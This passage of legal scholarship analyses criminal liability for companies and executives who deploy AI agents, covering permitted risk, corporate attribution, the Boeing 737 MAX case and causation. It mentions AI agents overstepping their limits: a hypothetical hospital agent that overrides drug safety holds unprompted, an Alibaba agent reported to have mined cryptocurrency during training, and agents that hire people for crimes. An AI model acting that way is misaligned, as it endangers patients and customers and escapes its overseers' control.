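Giannini and Kwik's comparison between AI and defective brakes is less convincing. The owner of a car with bad brakes need not understand hydraulics to see what could happen, because the possible consequences are limited. Giannini and Kwik write that what a failing AI could do is "theoretically limitless". But a deployer limits what an agent can do by choosing its tools and permissions. The hospital agent can release drugs or hold them back, and the memo describes how that could kill someone. The executive foresaw a category of harm, just as the owner of the car foresees hitting a pedestrian. If a court required them to foresee the harm in more detail, it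 would have to acquit both.

The argument is stronger against a company that gives a general-purpose agent access to a customer's entire computer system. The company may know that the agent occasionally does something destructive without knowing whether that means deleting holiday photographs or shutting down a ventilator. Being aware that the agent might delete photographs does not amount to being aware that it might shut down a ventilator.

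### Permitted risk and social utility

Gless, Silverman and Weigend, writing on self-driving cars, describe two opposite conclusions that people might draw because no one can eliminate the danger from robots. One is that the people behind a robot are never liable for negligence, because the machine acts on its own. The other is that they are always liable, because they can foresee that it may do any kind of harm. The three scholars reject the first. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot excuse the resulting deaths by saying that tigers are uncontrollable, and a robot's unpredictability likewise creates a duty to take care.

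Taken alone, the tiger argument is too broad. It would make selling ordinary cars a crime, because anyone who sells them can foresee that some will kill people. German law avoids this result through permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). A person who follows the rules of a useful but dangerous activity does not commit a crime merely because the danger comes about. A driver who is sober, attentive and within the speed limit is not guilty of negligent killing if a child runs out in front of the car and is killed, even though every driver knows that traffic kills children.

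Legislation and technical standards help define how much risk the law permits. Where these do not cover a situation, German courts consider what a careful and conscientious member of the trade would have done. Obeying every rule is good evidence of care but not a complete defence, since the defendant may have known of a danger the rule-makers overlooked.

Many German scholars also apply the doctrine to intentional crimes. In a common textbook example, a nephew persuades his rich uncle to go for a walk in a thunderstorm, hoping that lightning will kill him, and it does. The nephew wanted the death but created no risk that the law forbids, so he is not guilty. On this view, a court should first ask whether the hospital agent was too dangerous to release, and only then whether the executive accepted a death or trusted the nurses. If the risk was permitted, even an executive who did not care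 about patients would be innocent.

A 2012 accident near Aschaffenburg, Bavaria, shows how the doctrine could apply to automation. A driver had a stroke and lost consciousness, and the car's lane-keeping system held it on the road until it reached a built-up area, where it killed a woman and her child. Without the system, the car would probably have left the road earlier. The legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf treats this as permitted risk, because such systems prevent accidents and the manufacturer had to take only reasonable precautions against rare failures. A manufacturer that heard of the accident and ignored it when designing the next model would have a weaker claim that the risk was permitted.

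In American law, the requirement that the risk be unjustifiable serves much the same purpose. The social utility of an AI agent therefore counts in the executive's favour in both systems, but a German deployer can more often point to a written standard, while an American one may not learn until the verdict whether the risk was acceptable.

How much weight social utility deserves is a policy question. According to the opening chapter of *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024), it should be one criterion in setting standards of care, which should not be so strict that they stifle progress. The chapter accepts that exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot might reasonably count as criminal negligence when such robots first reach the market. In the longer run, it favours strict licensing and compensation over punishing people merely for developing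 and selling robots that learn. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, also doubts that liability for releasing an unpredictable device should be criminal.

These doubts about unpredictability in general are much less help to someone who has measured a particular danger and turned down a way to reduce it. A licence would narrow the dispute, because the regulator would already have decided which failure rate to tolerate and which precautions to require. Without a licence, the two sides will argue about what the agent replaced.

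### Three deaths a year, or one in five years

The original hospital example leaves out how many patients died before the agent was released. Suppose that the manual process caused three deaths a year or, in a second version, one every five years. The table shows the expected deaths in the first year under each of the company's four options, assuming that the manual process continues until the agent is released and that the company can add the sign-off to an agent already in use.

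| Option | If the manual process caused three deaths a year | If it caused one every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the manual process | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Release at once, without the sign-off | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait two months, then release with the sign-off | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Release at once and add the sign-off after two months | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the manual process caused one death every five years, the executive's decision multiplied the expected deaths by five. Waiting would have exposed patients to very little risk, about 0.03 expected deaths over the two months. The company might say that the agent freed nurses to save lives elsewhere, but it would need figures to support that, and requiring the sign-off would have kept most of the benefit anyway. A jury could easily find this risk unjustifiable, and might well find a gross deviation too.

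The version with three deaths a year is harder. Releasing the agent at once cut expected deaths by two-thirds, from 3 in 5,000 orders to 1 in 5,000. Every patient therefore had reason to prefer the agent before anyone knew whose order would go wrong. Waiting another two months with the manual process would have caused half a death on average, compared with a sixth of a death under the agent.

For the first six months or so, releasing at once has, on average, saved more lives than waiting two months would have. The patient died in month five, so the executive has a good answer to a prosecutor who says that the executive should have waited.

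The company's reason for hurrying does not answer a prosecutor who points to the last row of the table. That reason lasted two months, and it did not justify running the agent without the sign-off in month five. The company could have released the agent at once and built the sign-off in the meantime. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation with dirty hands has the same problem, because the operation was worth the risk but did not require dirty hands.

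Part of the risk is therefore unjustified even in the safer version if the company could have added the sign-off at a reasonable cost. German law should reach a similar result, because permitted risk depends on proper precautions. A car maker, for example, cannot justify leaving out seat belts on the ground that its cars are already safer than motorcycles.

It is less clear whether the executive deserves a conviction. The Code requires a gross deviation, and many jurors would hesitate to imprison somebody whose decision was expected to save two lives a year. An executive at another hospital company who kept a process that killed three patients a year would probably face no charge. Convicting the first executive would teach others to keep dangerous old methods. The case for conviction is much stronger if the engineer said in month three that the sign-off was ready and the executive refused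 it, and weaker if nobody mentioned that the sign-off could be added later.

The comparison also depends on what the executive knew when approving the release. If the company counts the deaths under the manual process only after its lawyers ask for the figure, the count may be evidence that the agent was useful, but not that the executive weighed those deaths in the decision.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes on average can still be unfair to some patients. Suppose it makes fewer mistakes with adults but more with children, whose doses depend on body weight. The parents of a child who dies will not accept that fewer deaths among other patients justified the risk. If the memo had broken down the failures by age, the executive would have known that the child faced a greater risk than the agent's overall record suggested.

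### What Waymo's figures can prove

Self-driving cars are among the few AI agents with a long record to compare with human performance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November.

If that figure is right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars prevents about four in five injury crashes. A prosecutor could not sensibly claim that putting them on the road at all is an unjustifiable risk, even though Waymo must know that the cars will sometimes hurt people. In Germany, the same figure would support an argument for permitted risk.

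But the analysis is Waymo's own, and it depends on which human drivers count as comparable. A fair comparison has to account for people also driving at night on icy country roads, where Waymo does not operate. The figure also measures injuries, while a manslaughter trial concerns a death, and deaths may not fall by the same percentage. American traffic kills somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo studied, which is a small number from which to estimate a rate.

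Even a perfect comparison would not show whether Waymo could cheaply have prevented some of the remaining crashes. Suppose a company's cars have 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, ten of them from a fault it knows how to repair. Leaving the fault alone is unjustified despite the company's excellent record, as in the sign-off problem but on a larger scale.

Waymo faced a fault of that kind in November 2026, when California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country and said there had been no collisions or injuries. If it had ignored the incidents and a car had later killed a road worker in a closed lane, the 82% would have been a poor defence, because the company would have known about a specific danger that the average doesn't reflect.

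### Executives who predict catastrophe

Some AI executives have publicly described a far greater danger than a wrong drug order. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance things would go really badly. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20%.

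These statements would be useful to a prosecutor. The executives made them voluntarily and in public before any catastrophe, so they can hardly claim later that they were unaware of the danger. A 25% chance of disaster is substantial on any view, and under the Model Penal Code it does not matter that they could not say how the disaster would happen. If the head of an airline said on television that its fleet had a one in four chance of crashing, and then sent the planes up, a jury would need little further proof of awareness.

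But the airline's chief would be talking about the airline's own planes. Amodei's estimate appears to concern AI as a whole, including other companies' systems and how people and governments may use them. Recklessness requires awareness that the defendant's own conduct may cause the harm. An executive can believe that AI has a 25% chance of ending in disaster and that the company's next model adds nothing to that chance, or even reduces it.

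The harm a person knew about may also differ from the harm that occurred. If the hospital executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, the signature would add almost nothing to the case about the patient who died in month five, because extinction and a missed safety hold have little in common except that both involve AI. Under Giannini and Kwik's three levels, the signature would prove only that the executive knew something might go wrong.

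Another weakness is that these percentages are opinions. The hospital memo's figure came from counting failures in 10,000 orders, but there is no sample of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count catastrophes. An opinion can still prove awareness, because awareness depends on what the defendant believed, but a defendant can more easily say that the number was meant to make people take the problem seriously.

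Relying heavily on executives' public warnings would also reward silence. An executive who privately fears a catastrophe and says nothing is no safer for the public than one who discusses that fear in interviews. Juries should give public warnings some weight, but much less than the company's tests of the system that caused the harm.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability for AI developers over public harm and systemic risks, and for users over risks that are common knowledge. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that a defendant was aware of the risk. But some commonly known risks, such as those of driving, are widely tolerated, so the rule for users would still need a way to separate tolerable risks from criminal ones.

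Suppose an executive believes that one release raises the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. Each person on Earth then runs a smaller risk than a hospital patient runs from a single order. The chance that the release kills anyone in this way is also only one in 100,000. Yet with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80,000. The expected number of deaths can be high while the chance of any death is low because the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. In the hospital example, patients die one at a time, so the two rise together.

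The Code does not specify which number matters. After *Hall*, an American court could find the risk substantial because of how many lives were at stake. Only an enormous benefit would then justify the release. A Dutch court would probably find no considerable chance, however grave the harm.

The executive would probably argue that someone less careful would otherwise have built the same system. Like the hospital's argument about the manual process, this compares the risk with what would have happened anyway. But the hospital could count the deaths under its old process, while an AI company would be guessing about its rivals, and each rival could make the same claim. Even if the guess were right, it would at most justify building the system, not leaving out a precaution the company could afford.

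Public statements would matter much more if they described the kind of harm that later occurred. Suppose an executive has said that AI may soon help terrorists make a virus. The company's tests then show that its new model gives useful help with this, and the executive releases it without the available filter. A terrorist uses the model to make a virus that kills people. The tests prove what the model could do, and the earlier statement undermines any claim that the executive did not take the danger seriously.

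Nobody could be prosecuted after human extinction, and reckless endangerment is the only one of the Code's offences discussed here that a prosecutor could charge before it happened. The prosecutor would still have to prove that this particular system put people in danger and that the executive knew it, and an interview about AI in general cannot prove that.

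## Whose knowledge counts inside a company

In the hospital example, the executive both knows of the danger and has the power to do something about it. In large companies, that knowledge and power usually belong to different people. Suppose a project manager had shortened the engineer's memo on its way up and left out the predicted deaths. The executive would then have made the decision without knowing the risk, while the engineer who knew about it would not have decided anything.

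A prosecutor might respond by charging the company. But a company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. The rules vary so much that a company can be guilty in one country and innocent in another on the same facts.

### How senior the guilty person must be

American federal courts use a broad rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of a crime if any employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and a company policy against the crime is no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting visitors to the city. His managers had told him not to do this.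 A federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction under competition law.

The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for serious crimes. Under section 2.07, a company is guilty of manslaughter only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. States bring most homicide cases, and many have adopted versions of this rule, so the broad federal rule is less useful after a death than it may seem. An AI company might still be guilty because a vice-president "recklessly tolerated" the offence, for example by learning that a team keeps releasing agents without a safety check and letting it continue, even if the vice-president never approved a release.

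English judges were stricter still. A company used to be guilty only if someone representing its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco shop was too junior to count as the company.

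The old rule protected large companies best. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore dismissed the idea. Prosecutors charged the operator with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit it because the evidence did not prove that any one senior person was guilty.

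Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all other crimes in 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, an organisation now commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that this applies to offences committed on or after 29 June 2026. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The head of a hospital products division could well qualify. But the prosecutor must still find one senior person who is guilty of the whole offence, and the ferry prosecution had no such person.

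### Judging how a company is run

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does not require that search. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The failings of senior management must be a substantial element in the breach, but no individual has to be guilty of an offence. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. A convicted organisation faces an unlimited fine, and nobody can go to prison under the Act.

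Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a firm with eight employees, became the first company convicted under the Act in 2011, after a trench collapse killed a young geologist. The court fined it £385,000. Most of the companies convicted since have also been small, so the Act has not yet done much against the large, layered organisations that prompted it. The Act also abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, and courts have yet to decide whether the 2026 rule makes companies liable for it again when a senior manager commits it.

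Australia's federal criminal code allows a court to attribute recklessness to a company based on its culture. A prosecutor can prove that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Under the code, culture can include an unwritten practice in one department, such as always releasing software on the promised date. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, and most homicide law in Australia is state law. Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia as a policy adviser, points out that these offences expose officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work.

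Canada changed its rules in 2004, largely because of an explosion that killed 26 men at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. For crimes of negligence, a court can combine the conduct of several employees if the responsible senior officers also fell markedly short of reasonable care in preventing the offence. For other crimes, a senior officer must have taken part, directed the work or knowingly failed to stop it. "Senior officer" includes anyone who manages an important aspect of the business. In 2009, a hanging platform collapsed in Toronto and killed four men, including the site supervisor. The building company, Metron Construction, was convicted because the supervisor counted as a senior officer.

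Some legal systems do not convict companies of homicide. Germany can impose a regulatory fine on a company, ordinarily up to €10 million plus its profits from the offence, if one of its leaders commits a crime or fails to supervise staff properly. Italian criminal courts impose what the law calls administrative penalties on companies, as one did on ThyssenKrupp's Italian subsidiary after the Turin fire. Brazil convicts companies only of environmental crimes, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings.

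### Adding up what employees know

A court could add together what different employees knew instead of looking for one guilty person. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

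The hospital memo forecasts one death a year by multiplying three numbers: 5,000 orders a year, 4 wrong overrides in 10,000 orders, and a one in two chance that a nurse misses an unsafe order. Suppose the sales director knows the first number, the engineer the second and a nursing adviser the third, and they never share them. Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, the company would know everything it needed to make that forecast, although nobody working there had done the calculation.

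It is hard to call that recklessness. In *Bank of New England*, a court could list and combine the fixed facts that employees knew about a reporting rule, but a person cannot consciously disregard a forecast that nobody has made. Even in that case, the prosecutor had to prove separately that the bank had acted wilfully. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), argue that courts and commentators have read far too much into the decision.

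In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let prosecutors prove homicide against a company by combining what several employees had known and done. A nursing home resident went out of the front door in her wheelchair, fell down the steps and died. Because of a series of staff mistakes, she was not wearing the bracelet that would have set off an alarm at the door. The court held that a company could be guilty of involuntary manslaughter only if at least one employee was individually guilty. The same court had upheld Welansky's conviction after the Cocoanut Grove fire, but despite its broad definition of recklessness, it would not find a company reckless by adding together the carelessness of several employees.

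The Australian code seems to draw the right line. It lets a court add up the conduct of many employees to find a company negligent, but not to find it reckless. Failing to bring the sales director, the engineer and the adviser together is a serious failure of organisation, and the English Act of 2007 could punish it as one.

### Declining to run a test

An executive might also prefer that nobody does the multiplication. The Supreme Court's main modern ruling on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), held that defendants count as knowing a fact if they believed there was a high probability that it existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In that civil case, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied most of its design, then hired an American lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court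 took the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts now use its two-part test.

Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as help a terrorist make a virus. Skipping such a test would not usually amount to wilful blindness. A manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could give such help does not believe this is highly probable. If a manager skips the test because it would delay the launch by six weeks, that is a bad reason, but the manager is not trying to avoid finding out what the model can do.

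The case is much stronger if the company starts the test and stops it when the early results look alarming. Those results supply the belief, and stopping is a deliberate step. It could also qualify if a manager tells outside testers to leave out one subject because of what colleagues have already found.

The manager who sees a 20% chance may still be reckless, because wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires a stronger belief than recklessness does. Wilful blindness therefore matters mainly for offences that require knowledge. Even there, it can establish knowledge of an existing fact, such as what the model could do, but not practical certainty that somebody would die.

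In a large company, the person who avoids knowledge may not be the one who suspects anything. If an executive hears a worrying casualty estimate and then tells engineers never to put such estimates in writing, the rule is good evidence of wilful blindness. A successor who inherits the rule and has heard nothing is in a safer position, and in most American courts the company is too from then on.

### Treating the AI system as an employee

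Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes changing the rules of attribution so that a court does not have to start with a human. As Slabe summarises the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's, much as an employee's does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns in the harm.

Slabe prefers an offence based on harm alone, and also has two objections to extending respondeat superior to AI. The first is that, under the doctrine, a company's precautions have no bearing on its guilt. That is equally true when the employee is human, as in Hilton's case, so it is a better argument against the doctrine itself than against extending it to AI. The second is that an AI system has no state of mind, and the pattern from which a court would infer one may be difficult and expensive to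 prove.

Even a well-proved pattern may be weak evidence of recklessness. The hospital agent wrongly overrode a hold in one of every 2,500 orders. If a human pharmacist made mistakes at that rate, a jury might call the pharmacist careless but would have no reason to infer that the pharmacist had seen the danger and ignored it. The memo would still be the best evidence of recklessness. Diamantis's proposal works better for the Law Commission's example of a system that misleads investors. Lies that increase whenever they raise sales look a lot like fraud, and the company could be guilty even if no employee had read the messages.

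*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes the less radical proposal that features of an AI system be treated as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The use of safety design is the most convincing. If an agent can override a safety hold without alerting anyone, a court can learn something about the care its designers took. But the agent's pursuit of its goal of getting drugs to patients is not evidence that the executive accepted a death.

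### The Boeing 737 MAX

The prosecution of Boeing tested several of these rules on an automated system. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only in an unusual high-speed turn, then extended it to almost the whole range of flying speeds. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which Boeing signed in January 2021, the company told the officials who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy about the change, but not the separate group that decides how much training pilots need. That group required only a course that pilots could take on a tablet, which saved airlines the cost of simulator sessions and made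 the aircraft easier to sell.

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group they were responsible for informing. According to the agreement, the pilots acted within the scope of their employment and partly to benefit Boeing, which is all that respondeat superior requires. The agreement also states that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. On those facts, Boeing would probably have escaped conviction under the Model Penal Code's rule, and perhaps under England's new one, since the leader of one technical team may not be a senior manager.

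The charge was conspiracy to defraud rather than manslaughter for reasons other than attribution. In a 2024 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Department of Justice said that federal manslaughter law covers only deaths within a special American jurisdiction, and neither crash had happened there. According to the department's *Government’s Consolidated Response in Support of the Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors had also concluded that they could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fraud had directly caused the crashes.

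According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Prosecute Boeing and Execs for Manslaughter*, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the 11 workers who died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. An old federal statute on deaths aboard ships applied, and it required only negligence. All the manslaughter charges against BP's two supervisors on the rig failed.

Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, was the only person tried over the aircraft. In November 2016 he had messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator at low speed, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes how the trial centred on what he knew. A senior engineer testified that he had later confirmed the MCAS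 change to Forkner by phone, but neither had made a record of the call. A Boeing test pilot said that the simulator had malfunctioned. The defence also produced documents that engineers had kept sending to Forkner's group without updating them. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

If Forkner's defence was true, Boeing's engineers knew about the change but were not responsible for telling the training group, and the people who were responsible did not know about it. Combining their knowledge would have made the company aware that officials were relying on false information, but it would not have proved fraud, which requires somebody to intend to deceive.

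The acquittal did not clear the company. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, said in McGraw Hill's *Here's What it Means for Boeing to Face Criminal Charges* (2024) that prosecutors do not have to convict the individual, and sometimes do not have to name them. Boeing had already signed a confession, and in 2024 prosecutors found that it had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. It agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor.

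A new administration then agreed not to prosecute. Boeing accepted a total criminal penalty of $487.2 million, half of which it had already paid, and promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety. In the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", given the confession. He dismissed the charge anyway because he had no power to overrule the prosecutors' judgement of the public interest. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) rejected a challenge by victims' families in March, and the court refused to rehear it in May. Reilly (2024) argues that Congress should ban deferred prosecution agreements when people have died.

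O'Connor also noted that Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, the same culture the government targeted in its case against the company. Under respondeat superior, the company was guilty through two employees, so no court had to examine how Boeing had let a safety-critical change go unreported to the people responsible for training.

### The engineer, the executive and the company

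The table applies these rules to the month-five death in the hospital example, assuming that releasing the agent without the sign-off was a gross and unjustified risk. In the second column, a product manager three levels below the executive reads the memo and approves the release. In the third, only the engineer knows the risk, and the executive approves the release without seeing the memo.

| Rule | Executive read the memo | Product manager read it and approved | Only the engineer knew |
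|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Company guilty | Company guilty | Not guilty, unless the engineer committed the crime or the court adds up knowledge |
| Model Penal Code | Company guilty | Not guilty, unless someone senior recklessly tolerated it | Not guilty |
| English senior-manager rule | Guilty of any offence the executive committed | Guilty only if the product manager counts as senior | Not guilty, unless the danger was obvious to the executive anyway |
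| English Act of 2007 | Probably guilty | Guilty if senior management's failings were a substantial element | Same |
| Canada, criminal negligence | Company guilty | Guilty if senior officers fell markedly short in preventing the offence | Same |
| Germany | Regulatory fine | Regulatory fine if a leader failed to supervise | Same |

Under the Model Penal Code, a company can reduce its risk of criminal liability by letting junior staff approve releases. Many software companies already do this because it is faster. A prosecutor would then look for someone senior who knew how the junior staff were making these decisions.

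The third column shows the worst result for the public, because the company had predicted the death and perhaps no individual is guilty of manslaughter. The 2007 Act fits this case best. An unread memo is damaging evidence under that Act, since a well-run company would make sure that a forecast of one death a year reached whoever approved the release. But the penalty would fall on the company, not the executive.

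The engineer is safest if they only wrote the memo, because a warning does not cause a death. An engineer who also switched the agent on, after calculating that a patient would probably die within the year, has knowingly taken the risk, and orders from above are no defence. Most jurors would probably sympathise with an engineer who warned the company and then did as instructed. They would have less sympathy for one whose job included certifying that the agent was safe, and who signed the certificate after writing the memo. That engineer could be easier to convict than the executive, because the memo proves what the engineer knew, whether or not anyone else read it.

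## Causation through an autonomous agent, and the cases brought so far

An executive who read the hospital memo and approved the release is not guilty of manslaughter unless the approval caused the patient's death. The defence could attribute the death to the agent, which overrode the safety hold without being told to, and to a nurse, who then missed the unsafe order. A company whose chatbot answered a killer's questions would blame the killer. Prosecutors therefore have to trace a death back through the actions of software and other people, and they have rarely tried to trace one to a company.

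### Whether the patient would have died anyway

Many people's conduct passes the but-for test for factual causation. The patient would also have lived if the hospital had never bought the agent, or if the company's founders had never met.

The test can still give the executive a defence. If the executive had waited two months, the agent would have been running with the sign-off by month five. The sign-off removes 90% of the risk, so the defence could argue that this patient had a 10% chance of dying anyway, and that 10% is a reasonable doubt.

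A prosecutor could check that argument by running the same order through the same version of the agent many times. If the agent overrides the hold every time, something about the order triggers the mistake, and the 10% figure still applies unless other evidence suggests that a reviewer would have spotted this particular error. If the agent overrides the hold only about four times in 10,000 runs, the mistake was mostly chance and would probably not have happened again. With the sign-off in place, the patient's risk of dying would then have been about 1 in 50,000, which is too small for any jury to call a reasonable doubt.

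### When a later act breaks the chain

Legal causation excludes people whose conduct contributed to a death too remotely or accidentally to justify blaming them. For crimes of recklessness, section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code requires the result either to fall within the risk the defendant knew about or to be of the same kind and not too remote or accidental. If the agent wrongly releases a drug and the courier carrying it dies in a road accident, the executive's approval is a factual cause of the courier's death but probably not a legal one. The patient, by contrast, died from taking the wrong drug, as the memo predicted.

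Lawyers call a later event that could relieve the defendant of responsibility an intervening act. English judges give most weight to an adult's free and informed decision. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had chosen to inject himself, even though this was predictable. In *R v Pagett* (1983), David Pagett fired at police officers while holding a teenage girl in front of him, and they shot back and killed her. His manslaughter conviction stood because the officers' shots were a reasonable response to what he had done, and so did not break the chain of causation.

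An AI agent's choice is not a free and informed decision in this sense, because an AI system is not a legal person. Courts are more likely to treat the choice like the behaviour of an animal or a faulty valve, which breaks the chain of causation only if it is extraordinary. The Law Commission's suggestion that defendants might blame an unpredicted output is therefore strongest when a system fails in a way nobody has seen before, and very weak for the hospital executive, who knew how often the agent overrode holds. Giving AI systems legal personality could revive the argument, and Mukherjee and Chang cite critics who fear that it would shield the people behind them.

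The nurse's mistake is no better as a defence. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), doctors treating a gunshot victim missed a complication that then killed him. The Court of Appeal upheld the gunman's murder conviction, holding that even negligent treatment would rarely break the chain of causation. American courts also tend to treat ordinary carelessness by others as foreseeable, though gross negligence may be different. Here the company had forecast in its memo that the nurses would miss half of the unsafe orders, so it expected mistakes like this one.

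A user's deliberate crime is much more likely to break the chain of causation, but in America it does not always do so. In November 2021 Ethan Crumbley, aged 15, killed four students at his school in Michigan with a pistol his father had bought him days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed his parents a disturbing drawing he had made, and they did not take him home. A Michigan appeals court sent both parents to trial because it thought a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable to them. Juries convicted both of involuntary manslaughter in 2024.

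An English court following *Kennedy* would probably be more reluctant to hold a developer responsible for a user's murder, however predictable the murder was. The Crumbleys also knew about a particular boy and a particular gun, whereas a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users usually knows only that some of them will be violent.

### Acting through an innocent agent

A person can also commit a crime through someone who is not guilty of it. Krook explains this doctrine, called innocent agency, using *R v Saunders and Archer* (1573). John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her. Not knowing it was poisoned, she handed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison, and Saunders was guilty of murdering the girl.

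Mukherjee and Chang consider an AI system the perfect example of an innocent agent, since it can carry out a complicated plan but cannot have a guilty mind. The Code refers to causing an innocent "person" to act, but this wording matters little because someone who kills with a machine, like Coco's general, is directly guilty. The innocent-agent doctrine adds nothing to the case against the hospital executive, who did not use the agent to harm anybody.

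Krook's more original concern is that the innocent agents could be human. An AI agent with a credit card can hire people through freelance websites, and one platform, RentAHuman, exists for that purpose. Krook imagines a terrorist whose AI agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage space and a fourth to buy tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and the person running it doesn't know what it is for, but the terrorist is still guilty, as Saunders was.

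If nobody ordered the crime, nobody is in Saunders's position. In another of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user is shocked to find out. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is responsible, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. That is right for crimes of intent, but for crimes of recklessness, the developer's responsibility depends on what it had seen the agent do before. Krook also describes an agent of the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. If a later version did the same on a customer's computers, Alibaba could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the risk.

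An agent might also commit a worse crime than the one its user ordered. Krook argues that the user would be liable for a crime of the same kind if they had foreseen it as possible, and relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). An English accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. A user who sends an agent to sabotage a factory, and foresees that it may kill a worker, is therefore not guilty of murder on foresight alone, but could still be guilty of manslaughter.

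### Tracing a death through several companies

Mukherjee and Chang propose a diagram called an Operational Agency Graph for cases with several companies and users. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows show who influenced whom. The court labels each arrow with what happened, such as "designed a weak safety filter", and rates its legal significance as heavy, moderate or light.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the request was innocent and the developer left out reasonable safeguards, the developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow becomes heavy too. Mukherjee and Chang would normally treat the user's act as breaking the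 chain of causation if the user defeated strong safeguards, but if the safeguards were weak, the agent's conduct is the risk that the developer created.

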